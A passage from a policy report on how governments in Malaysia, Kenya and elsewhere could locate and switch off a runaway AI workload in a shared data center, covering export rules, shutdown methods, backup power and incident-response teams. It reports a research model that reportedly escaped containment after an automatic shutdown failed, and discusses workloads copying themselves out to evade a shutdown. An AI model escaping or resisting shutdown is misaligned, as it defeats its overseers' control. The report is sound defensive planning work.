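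The user-based license requirement applies in every country. A supplier needs this license before sending advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the site will provide a significant amount of computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. To comply, data centers have to investigate their customers, including any indirect owners. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next.

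"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 chips

That many H100s would fit in 95 eight-chip servers. Using the earlier example's assumptions (1.4 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.3), they would draw about 1.4 MW, a thousandth of what all Malaysian data centers drew in August. With faster chips, it takes fewer to reach the threshold. An earlier US rule, which made it easier to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, covered chips below 21,000 TPP, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. About 570 chips at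 that limit would reach the 12 million threshold.

The threshold is low compared with the business it targets. Speedmatrix's 18 MW at DayOne could hold 13 to 17 times the threshold number of H100s, and a partner that used its full 49% allowance from Nvidia on a 10,000-chip site would have more than six times that number. But the 72 servers that Malaysian customs seized in June would have fallen below the threshold if they held eight H100s each.

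Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the limit. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single system. A data center that bought its chips for other customers also needs a license if it later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Sites that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

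The location-based license requirement covers five countries where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion: Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Advanced chips shipped there now need a license regardless of the customer. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions, monthly according to Stan. Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis, adds that BIS will decide applications case by case, considering the host country's export controls and how well it cooperates with the bureau.

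The table applies both requirements to some of the projects in these countries.

| Project | License because of the location? | License because of the users? |
|---|---|---|
| Speedmatrix's rented halls, Malaysia | Yes | Yes, if Alibaba or similar customers use more than the threshold |
| Firmus, Batam, Indonesia | Yes, unless the end user is a US company | Depends on its customers |
| Oracle, Batam, Indonesia | No, with monthly reports | Depends on its customers |
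| ByteDance at Pecém, Brazil | Yes | Yes, except for recommender systems |
| Google, Canelones, Uruguay | No | Depends on its customers |

The Brazilian project is the hardest to classify. TikTok's feed is a recommender system, so ByteDance could argue that much of the site's computing is exempt from the user-based requirement. But ByteDance also develops general AI models, and the exemption would not cover training them. Whoever enforces the distinction has to know what the servers in Ceará are doing, and Brazilian officials would need the same information in an emergency.

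Kenya, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay are not among the five countries. A data center there that serves Chinese companies is still subject to the user-based requirement, but the US government will have less routine information about who receives chips.

The penalties are far larger than those in the host countries' laws. According to Huxiu, a company that breaks the rule faces a civil fine of up to US$374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For a shipment of chips worth US$20 million, the fine could reach US$40 million, about 800 times the maximum fine for ignoring a notice under Malaysia's Cyber Security Act. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can bar a company from trading in goods that US export law covers.

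BIS also intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system among the possible responses. Huxiu reports that Indonesia has promised to implement the rule. Malaysia's government was learning about the rule at about the same time as the companies it regulates. Johari said that data centers in Malaysia should comply, and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects once it had details of the requirements. He also planned to ask Washington how the rule treats services to third parties.

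In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) had already maintained that chips for a company headquartered in China need a license wherever they are sent. But in the same guidance it assured genuine data-center operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's current claims about earlier remote-access arrangements open to dispute. A court might therefore find that the Alibaba arrangement, if it existed, was lawful when it began.

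### The blacklisting and MIDA's notice

On 23 November, a week after the rule, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List, Revell (2026) reports in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. Suppliers need a license to send a listed company anything that US export law covers, and BIS refuses by default. The seven include the Malaysian companies Speedmatrix and MSFusion and, according to ChinaTechNews, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba.

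The United States did not have to prove smuggling to do this. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the official justification is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, with no finding that any took place. Johari had been waiting for a much higher standard of proof, evidence of an actual re-export. In an emergency involving an AI system, the first warning is also likely to be about an unproven risk.

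Malaysia responded within hours of Revell's report, which appeared shortly before 6 a.m. Malaysian time on 24 November. By mid-afternoon, Tan (2026) reported in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* that the investment development authority, MIDA, would notify every data-center operator in the country and advise them not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services.

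The US list also placed PT Megaspeed International, the Indonesian company missing from MIDA's records, in Malaysia, which may be a mistake. Foreign warnings in an emergency could contain similar errors, and a host government that could not check its own records might spend hours looking for a tenant in the wrong country.

Removing the tenant took longer. On 3 December, DayOne told its banks that it would formally end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026). If DayOne uses the whole period, Speedmatrix could still be its tenant in early March, more than three months after MIDA's notice. The 90-day period is a poor measure of how fast DayOne could stop a dangerous workload, because ending a lease is a commercial process and a landlord can cut the power to a hall much faster,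 which nobody had asked DayOne to do.

### Malaysian capacity or US leverage

The fast response on 24 November is some evidence of Malaysian capacity. Within hours, officials had checked seven names against their records and agreed on a message for the whole industry. In the reference case, they could use the same records and contacts on the first day. However, the seven companies' names were already public, and the message was only advice. MITI promised action against anyone who broke the law, but it announced no penalty for an operator that simply ignored MIDA.

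The decision to act seems to have resulted mostly from US leverage. On 12 November, Johari could see no law to use against Speedmatrix. On 24 November, Johari's ministry advised every data center in the country to turn the company away. Malaysian law had not changed in between, and the government had announced no new evidence. The US government had issued the rule, blacklisted the company and warned countries that tolerate evasion.

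Investors added to the pressure. YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value in the week the scandal broke. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stalled, and that the delays could last up to six months. One said that no one would lend to a company once the United States had opened an investigation into it. According to The Business Times' sources, DayOne decided to cut its links with Speedmatrix because it needed to persuade investors to take another look at its prospects.

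Malaysia also has reasons not to go further than it must. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that approved investment in the first nine months of 2026 included about RM60 billion (roughly US$15 billion) from the United States, but also RM38 billion from Chinese companies. A former manager of a Malaysian data-center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity companies have signed for in Southeast Asia may never be built because of the new rule. Ministers may also have hesitated because they were reluctant to act against a company on the basis of foreign press reports, which would be reasonable for a government that respects due process.

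### Can foreign control make up for a weak host?

There is a good case that US export controls can make up for weak local oversight. The host countries don't make advanced AI chips, and a company that defies the US government may lose its supply. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should also learn a good deal from license applications and monthly reports about who receives chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, possibly more than those governments know. A country with few inspectors could ask the US government for a tenant's name instead of building its own register.

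The rule may also push the industry toward companies that the US government can command directly. Firms with US headquarters avoid the location-based license, which now gives them an advantage over rivals in Malaysia. If they come to run more of the data halls in Johor, more of the workloads there will belong to companies that must obey a US order, as Anthropic did in June when it withdrew two of its models. Such an order could stop a workload without the host's help, provided the company still controlled its software.

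In the reference case, the company has lost that control, so the limits of foreign leverage matter more. Export controls affect future shipments of chips, but chips already installed keep running. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, yet nearly a year and a half later Megaspeed's subsidiary was still renting 18 MW from DayOne. Someone in the building or with remote access to its equipment still has to switch the servers off.

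The US rule is also designed for a different kind of danger. It sorts data centers by where their customers are headquartered. An American company that loses control of an AI system in Johor could be fully exempt from the location-based license and have filed every monthly report correctly. The reports would probably help officials find the data hall, but they would not show that anything was wrong there.

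The US government may not share what it knows, either. According to Teoh, Singapore's authorities said in November that they had received "limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts during their own investigation in 2025, even though both governments wanted to stop smuggling and had carried out an inspection together. A request from another country might get even less help. If the Chinese government asked Malaysia to stop a runaway workload belonging to a Chinese company, Malaysian officials would need to act without relying on US export files, quite possibly while the United States was asking them for something else.

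A host country that can rely on foreign controls may never develop its own, because officials who are used to receiving the facts from abroad get little practice in finding them. Johari's statements give some support to this concern. The minister repeatedly cited the lack of foreign evidence or a foreign request, although Malaysia had authority over the halls, the landlords and the tenant, and could have asked Speedmatrix who its customers were.

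On the whole, though, US pressure seems to have built up Malaysian capacity, but mainly the capacity to count chips and keep them from leaving the country. Malaysia introduced its export permit under pressure from Washington in 2025, and the scandal of November 2026 led it to consider a monitoring law. Officials could use some of this capacity in an emergency, especially the lists of sites and tenants. It would help them less in identifying an end user or stopping one tenant's servers, because American export policy has so far given Malaysia little reason to practice either.

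The US government has not put Kenya or most Latin American countries on its list of risky destinations, so they have felt less of the pressure that prompted Malaysia to act. They would also have fewer US license records to use if a warning came.

### Treaties and data embassies

The texts of some major agreements offer limited support to a foreign owner or tenant who objects that a treaty forbids officials to inspect its data center.

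The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact whose members include Malaysia, Chile and Mexico, bars governments from requiring access to the source code of mass-market software as a condition of importing, selling or using it. The ban does not cover software for critical infrastructure. Another article limits a government's ability to require companies to keep their computing facilities in its territory. Neither article addresses entering a building or cutting its power, and the pact lets each member take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests.

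Mexico's agreement with the United States and Canada protects source code and algorithms. But it allows a regulator or court to require a company to hand over the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure.

Investment treaties are more likely to cost a government money than to keep its officials out of a data center. The ASEAN Comprehensive Investment Agreement, which covers Singaporean investors in Malaysia and Indonesia, requires fair and equitable treatment and compensation for expropriation. It has exceptions for measures to protect public order, human life and essential security. An investor whose data hall was shut down for a day could bring a claim, though a short shutdown for a documented emergency would be hard to portray as expropriation. Such claims take years, so the servers would be off long before a tribunal ruled,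 but the prospect of a claim might make a cautious minister hesitate to order the shutdown.

A data embassy is a much stronger barrier. It is a set of servers on which one state keeps its data in another state's territory, with protections like those of an embassy. Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement in 2017 for one in Luxembourg. The agreement makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and it protects the equipment there from search and seizure.

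That agreement covers the Estonian state's own data and systems, so it would not cover a hall of AI chips that a private company rents to customers. But if a host country placed a data embassy in a commercial building, its officials would have to work around the embassy in an emergency. They could not search the protected room to check whether the workload had spread there, and cutting power to the whole site would also take a foreign government's records offline. A host country negotiating such an agreement could ask for a separate room with its own power supply, and for a contact in the other government who can give consent at any hour.

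## Carrying out a shutdown

The table compares five ways to turn off the servers once a government has found the right hall and has the legal authority to close it. The times are rough estimates for one hall in a large commercial data center, counted from when the person responsible agrees to act.

| Method | Who acts | Likely time | What else stops | How officials can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
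| Halt the job | End user or tenant, remotely | Seconds to minutes | Usually nothing | The operator's logs, and a partial drop in the hall's power use |
| Switch off the racks | Staff on site | Minutes at a main breaker, hours rack by rack | Anything on the same circuits | A submeter reading near zero |
| Open the grid supply | The utility | Minutes for the breaker, then hours or days until the fuel runs out | Eventually the whole site | An inspection, since the utility's meter reads zero even while generators run |
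| Cut the network links | The owner's staff or the carriers | Minutes to hours | One tenant or the whole site, depending on where they cut | No traffic on any link |
| Seize the equipment | Police, with technicians | Hours to days, plus preparation | Every other customer on the seized machines | A list of serial numbers |

Halting the job does the least damage, but outsiders have trouble verifying it. Idle AI chips still draw power, so the hall's meter reading falls without reaching zero. Officials would have to read the operator's logs or take its word that the job has stopped.

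Switching off a hall rack by rack can take hours. A hall with 10,000 H100s in eight-chip servers would have 1,250 servers, or about 310 racks of four. Data centers usually feed each rack from two separate power lines so that it keeps running if one fails, and staff have to disconnect both. Two technicians who each disconnected one line a minute would need more than five hours. Larger breakers feed whole rows or the whole hall, and staff can open those in minutes if the wiring diagram is accurate. If it isn't, they may switch off the hospital group's servers by mistake.

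The owner's staff can usually isolate one tenant's network by unplugging its cables in the room where they meet the carriers' lines. This also stops the tenant's administrators from shutting the servers down from abroad, so they should try that first, unless the workload is attacking other computers or copying itself out of the building. In that case, staff have to disconnect the network first, and people on site then have to shut down the servers.

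Seizure suits a criminal investigation better than an emergency. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so seizing the hall's 1,250 servers would mean moving more than 160 tonnes. Police can also take too much. In June 2011, FBI agents interested in one customer of a hosting company in Virginia removed three racks, according to the company, and knocked dozens of its other customers offline. In the reference case, officers would do better to seal the hall after somebody else has switched it off.

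### Batteries, generators and fuel

A data center is designed to survive the loss of its grid supply. When the supply fails, batteries take over immediately and typically last 5 to 15 minutes. Diesel generators start within seconds and usually carry the load within about a minute. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost at once. That took about 1,500 MW off the grid, more than all of Malaysia's data centers drew in August 2026.

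After that, the servers can run for as long as the fuel lasts. Large diesel generators burn about 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a 50 MW facility at full load needs:

50,000 kW × 0.27 liters = 13,500 liters an hour

The Uptime Institute's tier standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. TIA-942, an American standard for data centers, has specified 72 hours at its third level and 96 at its fourth. The last column of the table assumes the facility draws 58.5% of its full power, the Malaysian average in August, and ignores the slightly lower efficiency of generators at part load.

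| Standard | Fuel for 50 MW | Lasts at full load | Lasts at 58.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime Institute, minimum | 162,000 liters | 12 hours | 21 hours |
| TIA-942, third level | 972,000 liters | 3 days | 5 days |
| TIA-942, fourth level | 1.3 million liters | 4 days | 7 days |

If the utility cut the supply as soon as the warning came, a site with the minimum amount of fuel would run out of power within the day, though only just at the average load. A site with 72 hours of fuel would still be running days after the deadline. The owner could also order more diesel, but a 36,000-liter tanker would add less than three hours at full load. The site would need about nine tankers a day, and police could turn them back at the gate.

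Some AI developers save money by running some of their servers without backup generators. Cutting grid power would stop those servers within minutes, so officials should ask about backup power before ruling out this method.

Texas has come closest to legislating a remote off switch for data centers. A 2025 state law requires new sites of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them during a power shortage. But the law is meant to save electricity for other customers, which it does just as well if the servers keep running on diesel generators.

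Officials who wanted a faster blackout would have to stop the generators too. A 50 MW site might have 17 generators of 3 MW each, plus a few spares, and each normally has an emergency stop button. With the generators stopped and the grid supply disconnected, the batteries would run down in minutes. But anyone who can get to the generators can probably also get to the breakers for the one hall, and switching off only those would keep the other customers running. The utility is therefore most useful if the owner refuses to help and the government is willing to shut down the whole site.

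### The off-grid proposal in Mombasa

The utility might have no power supply to cut at an AI data center planned for Mombasa, Kenya's main port. Amaco Energy Group, a Greek company, wants to build the US$1.5 billion center with its own power plant, which would burn liquefied natural gas. *Greek firm eyes Sh194 billion smart-power system for AI-data centres* (Wanzala, 2026) reports that the plant would be inside the port, use seawater for cooling and be completely independent of the national grid. According to Mwanaspoti's *Greek firm Amaco partners with US energy giant*, the gas turbines would come from the US company GE Vernova and sit on a power barge, a floating platform without engines of its own.

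The site may have a grid connection after all. Amaco's chief executive told Wanzala that one possible location, Kilindini Harbour, is convenient for selling excess power through a nearby substation. The utility could cut that connection, but this would only stop the site from exporting electricity, and the servers would keep running.

Waiting for the fuel to run out would take much longer than at a diesel site. Amaco's plant has no published size, but a hypothetical 100 MW plant running at 40% efficiency would burn about 960 cubic meters of LNG a day. A small storage vessel of 20,000 cubic meters would keep it running for three weeks. The port authority could refuse entry to the next LNG carrier, but that would stop the plant far too late in the reference case.

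The people who run the turbines could shut them down in minutes, although any batteries or diesel generators at the data center would then take over. Amaco plans to build the power plant and the data center as a single unit, so one company might be able to switch off both. It would help if Kenya required a phone number for that company's control room, and a separate breaker for each data hall, before approving the project.

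Kenya has time to do that. In August, Africa Sustainability Matters' *Kenya’s $1.5 billion offshore AI data centre proposal* described the plan as still exploratory, and Wanzala says construction would take 28 months after approval. The plan may also have changed. In November, The Standard's *Mombasa industrial park set for Sh90 billion power plant, AI project* reported on a scheme by Amaco and the industrial-park developer ARISE IIP that would cost about US$700 million, less than half the earlier figure. It is unclear whether this scheme replaces the port plan.

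### How fast operators and governments have acted

The AI developer OpenAI has the fastest documented stop. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI also listed the system among its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how Control Room stops a job. Monitoring software sends Control Room the job's ID. The next time the job asks a model for output, the servers that run the model check whether the job still has permission, and refuse the request if it doesn't. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the servers store permissions briefly before checking again. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all such requests until it is working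 again.

The system covers research inside OpenAI, while the company's public services have their own procedures. It also depends on the job requesting permission from OpenAI's servers, which a copy of a model on somebody else's servers in Johor would not have to do. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (Thubron, 2026) reports that in September, before OpenAI announced the system, an automatic shutdown failed and one of the company's research models ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

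State-ordered disconnections have taken anywhere from minutes to years, depending heavily on when the clock starts.

| Event | What the clock measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room, 2026 | From the decision to stop a research job until its output ends | At most 35 seconds |
| Egypt's internet shutdown, January 2011 | From the first large provider going offline until the fifth | About 13 minutes |
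| Fire at a data center in Pangyo, South Korea, October 2022 | From the start of the fire until the owner cut power to the building | About an hour and a half |
| Kenyan television, June 2025 | From the regulator's order until stations went off the air | Less than a day |
| Block on X in Brazil, August 2024 | From the court's order until providers began blocking | Hours, with a 24-hour deadline |
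| CyberBunker, Germany, September 2019 | From the start of the investigation until the police raid | Nearly five years |

Egypt and Brazil relied on a short list of licensed internet providers that their regulators already knew how to reach. A government could cut off a data center's carriers the same way, probably about as quickly, but that would only isolate the workload.

In the Kenyan case, the communications regulator ordered broadcasters to stop live coverage of protests, and the same day it switched off the signals of stations that carried on. A High Court judge suspended the order within about a day, and the signals returned. So Kenyan officials can quickly disconnect a private company's physical equipment when they already know where it is, but the case is also a good reason to worry about giving them more power to do so.

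CyberBunker was a data center in a former NATO bunker, and its operators rented servers to criminals. More than 600 officers took part in the raid, which followed five years of preparation. Much of that preparation went into building a criminal case, which an emergency shutdown wouldn't need, so the five years are a poor guide to how fast German police could have entered the bunker if they had to.

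The Pangyo fire is the closest match to the reference case, though the government gave no formal order. A battery caught fire in a building where the internet company Kakao had about 32,000 servers, and the owner cut all the power so that firefighters could use water. Everyone could see why the power had to be cut. In an AI emergency, the hall might look normal, and a night manager would be right to ask for proof before cutting off a paying tenant.

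### If the operator refuses or can't be reached

When the operator cooperates, the government's main job is to check that the shutdown worked. The tenant or end user halts the programs, and officials ask for logs and for readings from the hall's submeter. They might also ask the owner to open the breakers, in case the halt command failed on some servers.

If the operator refuses, officials have to go to the building's owner. The owner's staff may agree to act against the tenant once they have a written order, and the shutdown would then take perhaps an hour from when they receive it. If the owner also refuses, the shutdown would take much longer. Officials would need to bring electricians from the utility, because large sites take their power at high voltage and a police officer who opens the wrong cabinet could be killed. The electricians would understand the equipment but may never have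 seen the building's wiring.

An operator who can't be reached is less of a problem if the owner has staff on site. Large commercial data centers are normally staffed around the clock, while a small cloud company may have nobody awake. But the owner's staff would have to act without hearing the tenant's side, and they might not know which servers can safely lose power. A lease could allow the owner to disconnect a tenant who doesn't answer an official order within, say, 30 minutes.

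### What else goes dark

In October 2023, the cooling system failed at an Equinix data center in Singapore that both DBS and Citibank used. Customers could not complete about 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals. Both banks tried to switch to their backup data centers, but technical faults delayed the recovery. Officials in Johor therefore shouldn't assume that a bank can safely lose a data center just because it has a backup.

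Hospitals can go back to paper, but with difficulty. When both data centers of the Guy's and St Thomas' hospital group in London overheated in July 2022, staff lost access to patients' electronic records, and restoring every system took weeks. That outage was unplanned, but before a deliberate shutdown, even an hour's warning could let staff print medication lists and move urgent work elsewhere. Officials should therefore call hospitals before anyone opens a breaker that might affect them.

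The best-documented case involving government systems is the fire at South Korea's national data center in Daejeon on 26 September 2025. It started in lithium-ion batteries that workers were moving, and 647 government systems went offline, including postal banking and the main portal for public services. The fire directly hit only 96 of them. Officials shut down the other 551 because the cooling had failed and the servers could overheat.

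Three days later, only about a tenth of the systems were back. After two weeks, roughly 30% were back, out of a revised total of 709. The fire also destroyed an online drive that held 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files, with no backup elsewhere.

An orderly shutdown of one hall should do far less harm than the Daejeon fire. Nothing would burn, and the other halls would still have power and cooling. Much of the delay in Daejeon came from smoke, dust and damage to shared equipment. But the reference case could share one problem with Daejeon. Many of the 551 systems that officials shut down there as a precaution depended on equipment or software that had also gone down. Staff would need to know which systems rely on which before they could restart a whole site in the right order.

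Restoring power also carries risks. In May 2017, a worker disconnected the power at a British Airways data center near Heathrow, and an uncontrolled reconnection damaged the equipment. The airline canceled hundreds of flights over a holiday weekend.

Some of those affected will then want compensation. The AI tenant's loss is fairly easy to estimate. At the global average rental price, 10,000 H100s would earn about US$1.8 million a day. The losses of the banks and the hospital group could be much larger and harder to calculate, particularly if a patient were harmed.

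Leases often limit what an owner has to pay after an outage and excuse outages caused by obeying the law, so tenants may seek compensation from the government instead. Malaysia's constitution requires adequate compensation when the state compulsorily takes or uses property, and Kenya's requires prompt payment when the state takes property for a public purpose. It is unclear whether switching off a data hall for a day would count under either provision. A government could avoid some disputes by promising in advance to cover the losses of customers who had nothing to do with the emergency, which would also give the owner less reason to delay the shutdown while it gets legal advice.

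### The reference case in Johor and Nairobi

The table applies the seven steps to a shared data center in each city. "Documented" means officials have publicly done the step or something very close to it. "Plausible" means they seem to have the means but haven't shown it, and "unknown" means there is too little public evidence to judge.

| Step | Johor | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Know that the facility exists | Documented, from approvals and utility accounts | Documented for Digital Realty's NBO2; plausible for the others |
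| 2. Identify the tenant and end user | Documented for a tenant; unknown for an end user | Plausible for a tenant, by asking the owner; unknown for an end user |
| 3. Enter, or obtain records | Documented for routine visits; plausible at night | Plausible, with a warrant |
| 4. Issue a shutdown order | Plausible, if a law covers the hall | Plausible through a court; unknown within a day |
| 5. Cut the power or network | Plausible, with the owner's staff | Plausible, with the owner's staff |
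| 6. Confirm the stop | Plausible inside the hall; unknown elsewhere | Plausible inside the hall; unknown elsewhere |
| 7. Restore other customers | Plausible if they lost nothing but the network; unknown after a blackout | The same |

Suppose the warning reaches Malaysia at 10 p.m. on a Friday and includes the tenant's name. On an optimistic timetable, it would take two hours to check that the warning is genuine, two to find the hall in the investment records and one to reach the building's manager. The owner's lawyers might take another two hours. Staff could then isolate the network and open the breakers in about an hour, and officials could check the result in two more. The servers would be off by 6 a.m. and confirmed off by 8 a.m., ten hours after the warning arrived.

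Those times are guesses, and they leave 14 hours to spare. But one person who doesn't answer the phone until Monday could use up all 14. That person is most likely to be whoever can search the tenant records at night, because investment-promotion staff normally work office hours. If the warning gave only an IP address, officials would also need the carriers' help.

In Nairobi, finding the building should be quicker because the city has so few data centers, and the hall would probably be small enough for staff to switch off rack by rack. The main uncertainty is whether officials could obtain a court order in time. Cutting the grid supply would be an especially poor substitute, because countrywide blackouts in recent years have given Kenya's data centers practice at running without the grid.

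Malaysian or Kenyan officials could confirm only that the hall was off, and would need the foreign government and the AI company to look for copies of the model elsewhere. After Swedish police seized the servers of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay in 2006, the site was back online within three days. An AI workload could restart faster if a copy of the model and its programs were already on other servers.

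### Shutdown drills

No government appears to have published a drill in which officials find and switch off one tenant's AI servers in a shared data center. The United States has held exercises on related subjects. In June 2024, its cybersecurity agency, CISA, held a four-hour tabletop exercise in which government and industry experts talked through their response to an AI security incident, concentrating on how to share information. Some governments may have held more practical drills in secret, but an owner or a foreign government can't plan around unpublished results.

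Before a data hall opens, engineers commonly fill it with electric heaters that imitate the load of servers, then cut the grid supply to check that the batteries and generators take over. At this stage, a government could test its own shutdown procedure for very little money. An official would be given only the name of an invented tenant, and would have to find the building, contact the owner, get the order signed and have the right heaters switched off. Observers would time each step. No bank or hospital would be at risk because the hall would not yet have customers. Malaysia could try this at data centers under construction there.

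## How national incident-response teams have performed

There are no published shutdown drills, so real cyberattacks provide the best evidence of how officials in these countries handle a computer emergency. National incident-response teams (CSIRTs) deal with attacks every day, which gives them more practice than trade or energy officials at taking urgent calls about other organizations' servers. But nearly all of that practice is in helping victims get their systems running again, while the reference case would require officials to turn something off.

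### The teams

A dash in the table means missing information.

| Team | Parent body | Latest caseload | Round-the-clock cover | Can it compel a private company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACSA, Malaysia | National Security Council, in the Prime Minister's Department | 5,110 incidents, January–September 2026 | Yes, through a monitoring center | Yes, within the limits of the Cyber Security Act |
| CyberSecurity Malaysia | Digital Ministry | — | Emergency phone line | No |
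| BSSN, Indonesia | The president | 3.46 billion traffic anomalies, 1 January–12 November 2026 | Yes, at least for the national data center | Only to a limited extent |
| KE-CIRT/CC, Kenya | Communications Authority | 2.70 billion "threat events", July–September 2026 | Yes | Not on its own |
| CERT.br, Brazil | NIC.br, the nonprofit that runs the .br domain | 665,079 reports in 2020 | — | No |
| CTIR Gov, Brazil | The presidency's Institutional Security Office | — | — | No |
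| National CSIRT, Chile | ANCI, the cybersecurity agency | — | Emergency phone line | Yes, through ANCI |

Malaysia and Brazil each have two teams, so a foreign government could easily contact the less useful one. In Malaysia, NACSA holds the powers in the Cyber Security Act, but CyberSecurity Malaysia's response team, which dates from 1997, is the older contact for teams abroad. If that team received a warning first, it would have to pass it to NACSA before anyone could send the data center a legal notice.

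In Brazil, CERT.br takes incident reports about any network in the country and is funded by .br domain registration fees. It could ask the planned data center in Ceará for help, but it could not order the owner or ByteDance to do anything. CTIR Gov coordinates incidents within the federal government, so a private data center is outside its usual work.

Kenya's incident-response team, KE-CIRT/CC, belongs to the communications regulator, but the cybercrime committee, chaired by an Interior Ministry official, holds most of the legal authority. Chile has put its team and the legal authority in one agency by moving the team from the Interior Ministry to ANCI. The team has also had some practice, as ANCI lists a "cyberdrill" that the government and the International Telecommunication Union held in Chile in 2023.

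Indonesia's BSSN inaugurated 59 more incident-response teams in October 2026 to detect attacks, respond to them and restore systems, according to Setyadi (2026) in *Kukuhkan 59 TTIS, BSSN Perkuat Sinergi Keamanan Siber Nasional*.

### Why the caseloads can't be compared

Kenya's team counted about half a million times as many threat events in three months as Malaysia's team counted incidents in nine. These counts are almost useless for judging which country is under heavier attack, because a threat event in Kenya can be a single automated attempt to guess a password, while an incident in Malaysia is presumably something a person looked at.

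Techweez's *Kenya Records 2.7 Billion Cyber Threat Events in Three Months* (2026) classifies about 95% of Kenya's recorded events as "system attacks", mostly against internet providers and cloud companies. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) gives much lower numbers for the other categories, such as 8.4 million malware events compared with 70.8 million in Techweez's report. Techweez's figures are probably right, because they add up to the official total and allAfrica's don't.

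The Kenyan team also issued 20.3 million advisories in the quarter, or about 220,000 a day, so software must have sent nearly all of them. Automated warnings are useful to a company with an unpatched server, but counting them doesn't show how many emergencies the staff could handle at once. Estimating that would require knowing how many analysts are on duty at night, which the caseload reports don't include.

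The Star's *Nacsa records 5,110 cybersecurity incidents* (2026) compares Malaysia's nine-month total with 5,837 incidents "last year". If that covers all of 2025, the daily rate has risen by about 17%, from 16 incidents to nearly 19. If it covers only the same nine months, the number of incidents has fallen by 12%. Either way, the team handles many incidents that the public never hears about.

### Five incidents

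The table covers five incidents that the public did hear about.

| Incident | What it affected | First sign | Recovery | Who led | Help from abroad | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, April–May 2022 | 27 public institutions | — | Treasury still offline after three weeks | The president, under an emergency decree | The United States and Spain, among others | — |
| IFX Networks, September 2023 | 762 organizations in several countries | The company's outage at 5 a.m. | 90% of clients in 9 days, according to the company | In Colombia, the president's office and technology ministry | — | The company's security failures |
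| Indonesia's temporary national data center, June 2024 | More than 200 public agencies | Tampering with security software, three days earlier | Immigration in 4 days; 90% of services in 50 | The communications ministry and BSSN | — | Poor governance and no backups |
| Malaysia's airports operator, March 2025 | Computers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport | The operator's own report | More than 10 hours, according to press reports | The operator, with NACSA | — | — |
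| Kenyan government websites, November 2025 | Several ministries and the presidency | Defaced pages | Several hours | The Interior Ministry | — | A hacker group |

These five attacks are a biased sample. They became famous because people could not cross a border, file a court document or open a government website, and parliaments and reporters then asked why. When a team stops an attack in its first hour, there is usually no inquiry or news coverage. *5,110 serangan siber, Malaysia kekal bertahan* (Wanpa, 2026) reports that Malaysia handled this year's attacks quickly, which may well be true of most of them, but outsiders cannot check. The sample is also somewhat biased in the other direction, because companies and ministries can hide failures that don't disrupt a public service.

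The five cases therefore can't give a success rate. They are more useful for learning what the teams do in an emergency and what hinders them.

### Indonesia's temporary national data center

The Indonesian case is the most relevant of the five because it involved a data center with many tenants. Ministries and local governments were using a temporary facility in Surabaya until the government finished a permanent one. On 20 June 2024, ransomware disabled the Surabaya facility. The Jakarta Post (2024) reports that the attack crippled immigration processing at airports and that the attackers demanded US$8 million. The government refused to pay.

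BSSN may have had advance warning. Its spokesman said the agency had received a notification on 17 June about attempts to turn off Windows Defender, the security software that comes with Windows, according to the South China Morning Post. If someone read the notification when it arrived, officials had three days to disconnect the affected machines. But an alert of this kind is easy to miss among thousands of others, and investigators may have found it in the logs afterward.

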